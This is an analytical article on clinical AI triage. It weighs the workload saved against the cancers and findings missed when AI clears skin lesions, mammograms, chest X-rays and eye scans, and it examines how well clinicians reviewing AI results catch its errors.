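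For 10,000 urgent referrals, the table gives 3,690 second reads, 1,320 further reviews by hospital dermatologists and 780 patients who stay under hospital care. Suppose each of these remote reads and reviews takes three minutes, which is between the one minute that staff estimated with DERM's platform and the seven without it. Suppose each of the 780 patients also has one 15-minute appointment, the length recorded in Leicester. The total is roughly 445 hours, enough for 1,800 appointments, or about 150 for each of the 12 cancers found. To match that, the same time spent elsewhere would need to find about one cancer per 150 appointments. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* gives a similar figure for the follow-up work, estimating that dropping the second read would save about 900 hospital appointments and £60,000 per 10,000 referrals.

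Clinicians would therefore find more cancers by spending that time on other patients if at least one in 150 of those patients had cancer. About one in 17 patients referred urgently has cancer. The rate on routine lists is less certain, but the white paper reports that 23% of melanomas in 2018 came from routine GP referrals and that 37% of skin cancers came by routes other than the urgent pathway. If the 23% held for all skin cancers, the UK's referral numbers would imply about one cancer for every 30 routine referrals, and even a quarter of that rate would exceed one in 150.

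But this comparison counts cancers without considering how much harm a delayed diagnosis would do. Patients on a waiting list will eventually see a dermatologist, so an extra appointment brings the diagnosis forward by some weeks. A patient whose cancer DERM has missed has no appointment to wait for, and may not return until the lesion has visibly changed. That delay may do little harm if the cancer is a basal cell carcinoma, but it could be fatal if it is a melanoma, so the argument for dropping the review is much weaker if the company's mix of missed cancers is typical.

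It also depends on how the time is used. Second readers account for about two-fifths of the 445 hours, and those the company pays would not necessarily take on extra NHS clinics. Clinical experts told NICE that many patients removed from the urgent pathway might join the routine one instead, because DERM recognises only some benign conditions and cannot treat any.

For England's 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24, the second read and its consequences would take about 29,000 hours. That is the work of 23 full-time dermatologists, using the 1,260-hour year assumed in the Norwegian breast screening study. Dropping the second read would free useful time, but only enough to fill about a seventh of the vacancies. If hospitals used this time for patients with suspected cancer, they would probably find more cancers than the second read does.

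### How NICE came to allow conditional use

In draft guidance published in August 2024, NICE called for more research before the NHS used DERM, and said that any access should not rely on core NHS funding. DERM had a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma in the company's data, so NICE's committee warned that it might wrongly discharge one in 20 people with the disease. The committee accepted that a second read could reduce this risk, but doubted that DERM would then free any of dermatologists' time.

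Many of the responses NICE published argued that the committee should compare DERM with the care patients actually receive. A clinician at the trust that started the country's first teledermatology service for urgent skin referrals reported that DERM had missed six cancers, three of them melanomas, in more than 12,000 patients since April 2022. In the previous eight months alone, the trust had noticed 18 missed or delayed cancer diagnoses on its pathways without AI. The clinician called this evidence anecdotal. It shows that dermatologists miss melanomas too, but it cannot establish which approach was safer, because the clinician did not give the number of patients on the pathways without AI.

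A trust in East Anglia had already acted on similar evidence. It reported four missed cancers in almost 9,000 cases. In September 2024, its dermatologists stopped second-reading benign lesions so they could spend more time on possible cancers.

NICE's final guidance of 1 May 2025 allows the NHS to use DERM for three years, with core funding, while the company collects more evidence. The committee now found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. In one study, DERM found 94% of cancers and dermatologists reading photographs found 97%. In another, DERM found 96% and dermatologists examining patients in person found 94%. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, and in the first, the lower bound of DERM's confidence interval was 84.7%. These figures were already available when NICE wrote the draft. The main change was that the committee now judged DERM against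 dermatologists' performance and gave more weight to delays in existing care.

The guidance requires a healthcare professional to review cases of people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, it lists this review and regular accuracy monitoring among the extra protections that services should use "when necessary". NHS England advises sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". This condition is about how well a clinic runs the service, and NHS England sets no maximum miss rate for it.

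NHS England also wants the second read to continue for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. The company's data contained 26 cancers in patients with the two darkest of six skin types, and DERM found all of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. DERM's accuracy is least certain for these patients. Skin Analytics says they are typically 2–4% of the total, so reviewing them takes little time.

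### Results since the decision

It is not entirely clear who must collect the new evidence. NHS England wants hospital trusts to collect data with Skin Analytics, including how much dermatologist time they use before and after introducing DERM. Skin Analytics tells hospitals that it alone has this duty and that taking part is optional for them. Without those before-and-after figures, the next evaluation may have the same weak baseline as the last one.

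In February 2026, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, the independent assessment that NICE had used for its decision, which is based on older evidence. They found a sensitivity of 96.1% for any skin cancer and estimated that DERM could discharge about half of patients without a dermatologist. They also found substantial resistance among patients and clinicians to using AI without a dermatologist, and concluded that DERM's value would remain uncertain without better comparisons with existing care.

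The newer data come from a paper whose authors all work for the company, Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025, a period that includes the first months after NICE's decision. DERM found 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas, up from 95% in the earlier company data, and about 98% of both squamous and basal cell carcinomas. Of the lesions it ruled out, 99.5% were free of skin cancer, so about one in 200 was a missed cancer. That rate is somewhat higher than the evaluation's one in 300 but well within the evaluation's margin of error.

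These figures depend on second reads. To measure misses fairly, McLauchlan and colleagues included only lesions that a dermatologist had also reviewed, and they accepted the dermatologist's diagnosis as correct for benign lesions without a biopsy. A cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist classified as benign would therefore count as a correct discharge, unless a later diagnosis revealed it. Nearly a quarter of the lesions that DERM assessed had no confirmed outcome. As more hospitals drop the second read, fewer of the cases DERM rules out will qualify for this kind of study.

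## What is saved and what is missed when clinicians read only some of the cases?

A clinic can also let the AI choose which cases clinicians read. The time saved depends on how many cases the AI leaves unread, and the harm depends on how much disease is among them. Breast screening has the best evidence because researchers have tried cutting the usual two readings per mammogram to one or none.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

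The AITIC trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested the larger cut. Elías-Cabot and colleagues enrolled 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 at the public screening unit in Córdoba, Spain. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist looking, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* compares the results with those of ordinary double reading:

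| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 (63.6% fewer) |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 (15.2% more) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Two radiologists read each woman's images in the usual way, and the AI strategy gave a separate verdict on the same images. This makes the comparison precise, because differences between two groups of women cannot distort it. But 11 of the cancers were in examinations that the AI scored as low-risk and its strategy would have left unread. They were found only because radiologists read those examinations for the other strategy. Cancers that both strategies missed would surface later, and the trial cannot attribute them to either one, so the true number of cancers in the low-risk group is probably higher than 11.

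The higher detection rate also does not show that the low-risk group is safe to leave unread. The strategy gave radiologists AI support on the riskier examinations and removed them from the others, and only the AI support could increase detection. Of the 252 cancers found, 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by double reading. Of those 24, 11 were in the unread group, and radiologists using the AI read the examinations for the other 13 but missed the cancers. A programme that used AI support and still read every examination would have kept the gain and might also have found the 11 in the unread group.

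The two radiologists made 39,834 readings of low-risk examinations, about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers in that group. In the group the AI selected, there was one cancer for every 100 readings. At one minute per reading, as the Norwegian workload study assumed, each cancer in the low-risk group took about 60 hours of radiologists' time.

The strategy also increased recalls, from about 1,500 women to about 1,720. At an hour per recalled woman, also the Norwegian assumption, the extra assessments would take 220 hours, a third of the 664 hours saved on reading. The total time spent on reading and assessment would fall by about 17%, compared with a 63.6% fall in the number of readings. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that the recall rate met the trial's non-inferiority test, but OncoDaily reports that it failed. The test allowed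 a relative increase of 5% and the actual increase was 14.8%, so the recall rate must have failed.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which made up only 45% of examinations. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices of the breast. About one in 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations contained a known cancer, compared with one in 5,400 unread ordinary mammograms. The AI may be worse at tomosynthesis, or radiologists may be better at it, since the slices show lesions that overlapping tissue hides on an ordinary mammogram. If radiologists are better at it, both they and the AI missed some cancers on the ordinary mammograms, and the true rates for the two kinds of examination are closer than these figures. Eleven cancers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

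The number of cancers missed depends as much on the score threshold as on the software. In an earlier study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, leaving the lowest-scored 19% of mammograms unread would have missed no cancers. Leaving 53% unread would have missed seven, or 10.3% of those found at screening. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible, and three measured 20 millimetres. In AITIC, the unread group was larger but contained only 4.4% of the total cancers, most of them subtle.

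Elías-Cabot and colleagues say programmes need automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI's performance before leaving examinations unread, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

### Keeping one reader for every mammogram

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, used the same version of Transpara but kept at least one radiologist for every examination. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in the AI group and 109,692 for 52,872 women in the control group. This is a reduction of 44.2%, and the most this design could achieve was 50%, because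 one radiologist still read every examination. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and recalls were only slightly higher with AI, at 1,110 compared with 1,027.

Each woman in the MASAI trial had only one kind of screening, so researchers could count the cancers that each kind missed. They counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's standard, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

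These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With these included in the totals, screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI (a sensitivity of 80.5%) and 262 of 355 without it (73.8%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have done harm later, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating women for those does them no good. Some of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where unnecessary treatment is a particular concern, though about half of these were high-grade.

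MASAI is good evidence for reducing two readers to one, but it did not test reducing one to none. AITIC's figures give an idea of how much reading time that further step would save and how many cancers it could miss. If one radiologist had read each low-risk examination in Córdoba, readings would have fallen by 32% instead of 64%. Those 19,917 single readings would have taken about 330 hours, or 30 hours for each of the 11 cancers if the radiologist had spotted them all. DERM's second read was estimated to take a similar 37 hours per cancer, although that figure also includes follow-up appointments.

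Both trials used version 1.7 of Transpara, and newer software may leave fewer cancers in the low-scoring group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade mostly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

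EDITH, the largest trial now under way, will not test unread mammograms either. It will test whether one specialist with AI is enough for most mammograms, so a specialist will still look at every image. The trial began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026 and is expected to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 NHS sites over three years, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). A trial could answer the remaining question by leaving the mammograms of a random group of low-risk women unread and then counting their interval cancers. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, came closer than most to such a test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists in that trial. But ScreenTrustCAD had a paired design like AITIC's, so radiologists read those women's mammograms too.

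### An extra reading where the AI disagrees

Clinicians can also do extra readings for the cases where they are likely to find something. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which followed 10,889 women screened in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. When they decided not to recall a woman but the AI, a product called Mia, recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious areas outlined.

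That happened in 1,345 cases, or 12.4% of the total. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%.

Nearly two-thirds of the panel's reviews took 30 seconds or less. Even if every review had taken the longest time in its recorded range, the panel would have needed about 18 hours in total. With three people on the panel, that is five hours of readers' time per cancer. Assessing the recalled women, at an hour each, would add another five hours per cancer. The senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's suggestions, more than half of them because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. The AI could not use earlier mammograms. If a later version could, the panel would have far fewer cases to review.

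The AI flagged the 11 cancers, which human readers had missed. Four of them had already gone to a third reader, who decided against recall. This kind of review cannot find cancers that the AI misses, because the panel never sees cases the AI marks as normal. In GEMINI, the two ordinary readers could still have found those cancers, but an autonomous system has no such readers.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated ways to offset the extra review by reading less elsewhere. In their main version, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman need not be recalled. Together with the extra review, this would cut readings by 31% if one senior reader handled the disputed cases, or by 19% if three did. Detection would still be 10.4% higher, and the recall rate would barely change. The AI could not assess about a tenth of the mammograms sent to it, so the 31% reduction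 falls to about 28% when those are included.

These savings are less certain than the 11 cancers. They come from a simulation, which cannot capture how a reader may read differently when they know that the AI is the only other check. The interval cancers are also not yet known. Some of the authors work for the AI's makers, although the NHS and university team analysed the results in a workspace that the vendor could not access.

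A programme also has to set the AI's threshold for its own machines. In Aberdeen the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of a software update on the mammography machines. Google's mammography AI needed new thresholds when 12 NHS sites ran it on live cases, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A shift like this changes how many cases clinicians have to read and how many cancers are among the cases they don't read.

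### Chest X-rays that could go unread

A chest X-ray can show dozens of different problems, which makes it harder to rule everything out. In one early study, Plesner and colleagues ran ChestLink on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 429 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink correctly cleared 120 of them, or 7.8% of the total. Among outpatients, who are more often healthy, the share was 11.6%.

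ChestLink also cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. One of these showed a critical finding, a faint pneumonia that the hospital's report had also missed. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the hospitals' reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 99.1% for ChestLink. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who did not routinely write down unimportant findings and also had to avoid false alarms.

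A second Danish study by the same group tried to find the best threshold for another commercial product. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes the 1,961 X-rays, 730 of them unremarkable, and Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* gives the share of those 730 that the AI cleared at each threshold. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

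| Sensitivity the threshold was set to reach | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays that could go unread | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | about 1 |
| 99% | 47.1% | 18% | about 12 |
| 98% | 52.7% | 21% | about 25 |

Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99% doubles the number of X-rays that nobody has to read, but adds about 11 errors. Lowering it another step adds about as many errors again, but increases the share of X-rays that nobody has to read by only three percentage points.

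At all three thresholds, the AI missed fewer critical findings than the radiologists' reports. But its errors were more serious on average, probably because radiologists know why a patient has come and look harder for what matters. At the loosest threshold, the AI cleared an X-ray showing a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had sent that patient for a CT scan. The AI also cleared an X-ray on which a catheter may have entered the wrong vein, though the radiologist's report had missed that problem too.

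A Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, shows that a badly chosen threshold can make AI miss many more abnormal X-rays. With a cautious setting, the AI cleared 60 abnormal X-rays, four of which had urgent findings. With the product's default setting, which was meant for finding abnormalities, it cleared 311, including 28 with urgent findings.

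The best recent evidence is a silent trial, in which the AI runs on live cases but its output stays hidden and does not affect care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a product from Annalise on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. It labelled 12,422 (20%) as normal. Software compared these labels with the radiologists' reports, and experts examined the disagreements. After setting aside 412 cases in which the software had misread a report, they found 31 clinically significant misses. Most involved subtle lesions or lesions hidden behind other structures.

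Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05% of all X-rays, which is 0.25%, or one in 400, of the X-rays that would have gone unread. In an earlier evaluation on X-rays ordered by NHS GPs, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), the AI also cleared 20% of X-rays. The paper reports an error rate of 0.77% of all X-rays, or about one in 26 of those cleared. The radiologists who audited the 36 errors considered none of them clinically significant.

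The NHS performs more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. If Storey and colleagues' rates held across the NHS, about 1.4 million X-rays could go unread, and about 3,400 of them would show something clinically significant. Reading the 1.4 million at two minutes each, the median for unaided reporting in the Singapore study, would take about 46,000 hours, the work of 36 full-time radiologists. That is about 13 hours of reading for each missed finding, less than half the figure for low-risk mammograms, so the case for leaving X-rays unread is weaker than for mammograms. The comparison is rough, because a clinically significant finding on an X-ray is often less serious than a breast cancer, and radiologists would also miss some of the 3,400.

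AI and radiologists sometimes miss the same disease. In a UK trial that used AI to move suspicious chest X-rays up the reading queue, lung cancers took a median of 177 days to diagnose when both the AI and the radiologist had considered the X-ray normal, and 38 days when both had considered it abnormal. NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* also reports that X-rays show only about four in five lung cancers. Full review would not find the cancers that both miss, and a silent trial that uses radiologists' reports as its reference standard does not count them as misses.

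In the same trial, changing the reading order did not clearly shorten the wait for a lung cancer diagnosis. The median wait was 44 days with the AI and 46 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Storey and colleagues suggest giving the apparently normal fifth of X-rays lower priority, which is safer than leaving them unread but saves no reading time. The NHS's £20 million programme will bring X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029 as a second check for radiologists, and the NHS is not planning to leave X-rays unread for now.

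Outside hospitals, where more people are healthy, the AI could clear many more X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies in which the share cleared ranged from 15% to 99.8%, but these figures are not all comparable. The review gives 28% for the ChestLink study, which is the share of normal X-rays cleared. The AI correctly cleared only 7.8% of all X-rays in that study. The 99.8% comes from a million X-rays in India. Only 0.3% of them were abnormal, and the AI missed a third of those.

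The review relies most on its authors' own study in Moscow, where AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays from routine check-ups, with 290 misses. Costs, including the price of the AI, fell by 43.7% over five months. The review estimates that the saving would still be 40.4% if a second, independent AI also had to agree that an X-ray was normal. If two systems rarely make the same mistakes, this would be a much cheaper check than a radiologist. However, the review lists no false alarms among the 260,058 X-rays that the AI flagged as abnormal. That is hard to believe and casts some doubt on how the study decided which X-rays were abnormal.

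### Eye clinics and the cost of false referrals

The best measurement of time saved in eye care comes from a specialist clinic in Bangladesh. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023), Abràmoff and colleagues randomised whole clinic days, because patients seen on the same day share a queue. On 51 days, 494 patients with diabetes had the autonomous eye test, and those who tested negative could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. On 54 other days, 499 patients had ordinary care. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist per hour with AI, 40% more than the 1.14 it completed without it.

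A specialist working at the same pace can complete 40% more visits if the AI handles about 28% of them alone. That 28% is much lower than the 87% of patients ruled out in the screening example, as one would expect in a clinic where more patients have eye disease. The trial used the system made by the company that Abràmoff founded. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which left them less room to choose a flattering one. But that outcome was speed, so the trial does not show how much disease the AI missed.

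Having human graders check only the patients an AI flags can cost less than full automation. Xie, Nguyen and colleagues modelled Singapore's national eye-screening programme in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (2020). Screening by human graders cost US$77 per patient per year. Full automation, which sent everyone the AI flagged to a specialist, cost $66. Having human graders check the flagged patients' photographs before referral was cheapest, at $62.

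The reason is false referrals. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the AI flags 1,319 people, of whom 883 are healthy. Under full automation, all 883 take up a specialist's appointment. Suppose graders look at the 1,319 sets of photographs and clear 80% of the healthy patients. That avoids about 706 appointments, or roughly one for every two sets read. The check saves money if an appointment costs more than twice as much as reading a set, which is likely almost anywhere.

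This result does not support re-checking the patients whom the AI rules out. Nobody reads their photographs in either automated version, so the 64 patients whose disease the AI misses go undetected in both. Checking the flagged patients can only add to these misses, since graders will sometimes clear someone who is ill. The advantage of checking flagged patients would also shrink if the AI raised fewer false alarms.

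The newer *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* reports a similar pattern. In its model, AI working alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for two human readers, and brought the largest health gains. But it also produced 4,097 false positives and raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. Radiologists working with AI were better value. In Hill and Roadevin's UK model, by contrast, replacing both readers saved the most, partly because the model sets such a high cost for each human reading. Having a person check flagged cases saves money only if the readings cost less than the follow-up they prevent.

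### The designs compared

The results below come from different diseases and methods, and only MASAI followed separate groups of patients to see what each kind of screening missed.

| Study | Who reads what | Work saved | Disease missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AITIC, mammograms | Two radiologists read the riskiest 36%; nobody reads the rest | 63.6% fewer readings | At least 11 cancers in 19,917 unread examinations |
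| MASAI, mammograms | Two radiologists read the top-scored examinations; one reads the rest | 44.2% fewer readings | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with double reading |
| GEMINI as run, mammograms | Two people read everything; senior readers review 12.4% again | None; about 6% more readings | Not yet known; the review found 11 extra cancers |
| GEMINI main simulation, mammograms | AI replaces the second reader when it agrees not to recall; senior readers review disputed cases | 19–31% fewer readings | Not yet known |
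| ChestLink in Denmark, chest X-rays | Radiologists read all but the 8.5% that the AI clears | 8.5% fewer X-rays to read | 10 abnormal X-rays among 130 cleared, one of them critical |
| Storey and colleagues, chest X-rays | Radiologists would read the 80% that the AI flags | 20% fewer X-rays to read, if the rest went unread | 31 clinically significant misses among 12,422 cleared |
| Bangladesh trial, eyes | A specialist sees the patients whom the AI does not rule out | 40% more visits per specialist per hour | Not measured |
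| Singapore model, eyes | Graders check only flagged patients | Costs $62 per patient, against $77 with human graders alone | The AI's misses, plus any ill patients whom graders clear |

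## Do clinicians who review every case catch the AI's mistakes?

Full review protects patients only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong. Two rates describe how well a reviewer does this. The catch rate is the share of the AI's misses that the reviewer reverses. The false override rate is the share of the AI's correct results that the reviewer reverses.

Suppose an AI misses one case of disease in every 1,000 it rules out, and a reviewer catches 50% of those misses but wrongly overrides 5% of the AI's correct results. Over 10,000 ruled-out cases, the reviewer would on average find disease in five patients and overlook it in another five, and the clinic would call back about 500 healthy people.

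A miss rate of one in 1,000 is realistic for mammography. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, reports AI miss rates between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the threshold. A false override rate of 5% may be too low, since the dermatologists who re-read DERM's discharges reversed more than a third of them to find seven cancers. As the AI improves, reviewers also reverse more correct results for each miss they catch, unless they become less cautious. If the AI missed only one case in 10,000, the same reviewer would reverse about 1,000 correct results for every miss caught.

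Hospitals can easily count how often reviewers disagree with the AI, but that count doesn't measure how often reviewers catch its mistakes or how often they wrongly overrule it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results for pulmonary embolism. In the other 3%, the radiologists could mostly have caught emboli the AI missed, or mostly have reported emboli that weren't there. Only a reference standard can distinguish the two.

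### How many misses reviewers caught

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested something close to full review. Four radiologists re-read the mammograms of 220 women with the first reader's marks on the screen. The first reader was an AI in a random half of cases and one of five radiologists in the rest. The reviewers could accept marks, dismiss them or add their own. Counting each breast separately, there were 1,760 reviews:

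| First reader's result | Reviews | Reversed by the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (5.5%) |
| Correctly flagged a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |

These figures combine cases first read by a radiologist with cases first read by the AI. The reviewers were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers, especially when the AI had read first. In those cases, review raised specificity from 71.5% for the AI alone to 79.5%, but sensitivity only from 83.6% to 85.2%. When a radiologist had read first, review raised average sensitivity from 84.3% to 90.7%. Reviewers wrongly dismissed 13 cancers, all of which the AI had flagged.

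About a fifth of the reviews involved cancer, which may have made the radiologists more alert than in routine screening. The radiologists also lacked earlier mammograms, which would normally help them.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often readers find cancers that AI has missed. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same images with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it, even though they had seen every image before.

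Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on images of the missed cancers, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. A change this small seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The study was small, with ten readers and 14 cancers, and the AI was wrong in nearly half of the 60 cases. In a clinic, the AI is nearly always right, so readers would have more reason to trust it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise AI makers to set their products to miss as little as possible, because readers can dismiss false alarms.

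### Why errors get past a reviewer

One reason reviewers miss the AI's mistakes is that the mistakes are so rare. At the miss rates in the systematic review, a radiologist who re-read 5,000 ruled-out mammograms a year would encounter one to six cancers the AI had missed. Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people overlook a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. He was discussing triage that leaves radiologists with the riskier half of mammograms, which could double the share with cancer from 0.4% to 0.8%. Reviewing ruled-out cases has the opposite effect, because it gives radiologists the images least likely to show disease.

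Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny. In the best-known test in mammography, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on the standard scale of suspicion (described in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

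When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The size of the effect in a clinic is unknown, because no patient depended on the answers and the AI was wrong far more often than products in use. But ten correct suggestions were enough to build trust, and a reviewer in a clinic would see hundreds between misses.

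In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Doctors also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a particular risk with all-clear results, which take a long time to check.

### When the reviewer and the AI miss the same disease

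Even a reviewer who ignores the AI's answer will miss some of the same cases, because a faint or hidden lesion is hard for both. Suppose the AI misses a share *a* of diseased patients and the clinician, reading alone, misses a share *h*. The share that both miss is

both miss = a·h + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·h(1 − h))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If each misses 20% of diseased patients, a ρ of 1 means that they miss exactly the same ones. The catch rate in this example is 80% × (1 − ρ).

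| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Diseased patients whom both miss | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The clinician is equally accurate in every row. A hospital whose reviewers showed 80% sensitivity in tests on ordinary cases could therefore have almost any catch rate up to 80%.

Sossavi and colleagues' reviewers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. They missed 12% of cancers overall, so they would have missed about six of those 52 if their errors had been independent of the first reader's. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the reviewers' errors and the first reader's. Some of the 32 cancers were hard to see, and some reviewers may have followed the first reader.

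Taib and colleagues' experiment helps to separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the images. Without AI, readers missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed. Seeing the AI's output raised that figure by 32 percentage points, so in that test the AI's influence caused at least as many misses as the difficulty of the images. The readers' false alarms overlapped with the AI's even more than their misses did. Without AI, they correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged.

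However, AI and clinicians often miss different cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI flagged 25% of interval cancers, which human readers had not detected at screening. Sossavi and colleagues cite research in which AI tended to overlook very small lesions without calcium deposits, while people more often missed larger, calcified tumours. A clinician can therefore catch some of the AI's misses, and would catch more by concentrating on the kinds of lesion it tends to miss.

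### Should a clinician see the AI's prediction at all?

An experiment with radiologists suggests that many cases are better left to either the clinician or the AI alone. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The reference standard was the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

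The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average and slowed them by about 4%. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. Ideally combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own judgments would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, so the predictions were useful but the radiologists used them badly.

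To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model of belief:

log-odds with AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

Log-odds express a probability so that independent pieces of evidence add up. A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that the radiologist did not already have. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI both miss the same faint shadow, their agreement reassures the radiologist more than it should.

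Reviewers can trust the AI too little on average and still trust it too much in particular cases. This finding is therefore compatible with the mammography experiments, in which readers trusted the AI too much, even though the two seem to conflict. Reviewers who make both mistakes will reverse many correct results and still accept some wrong ones.

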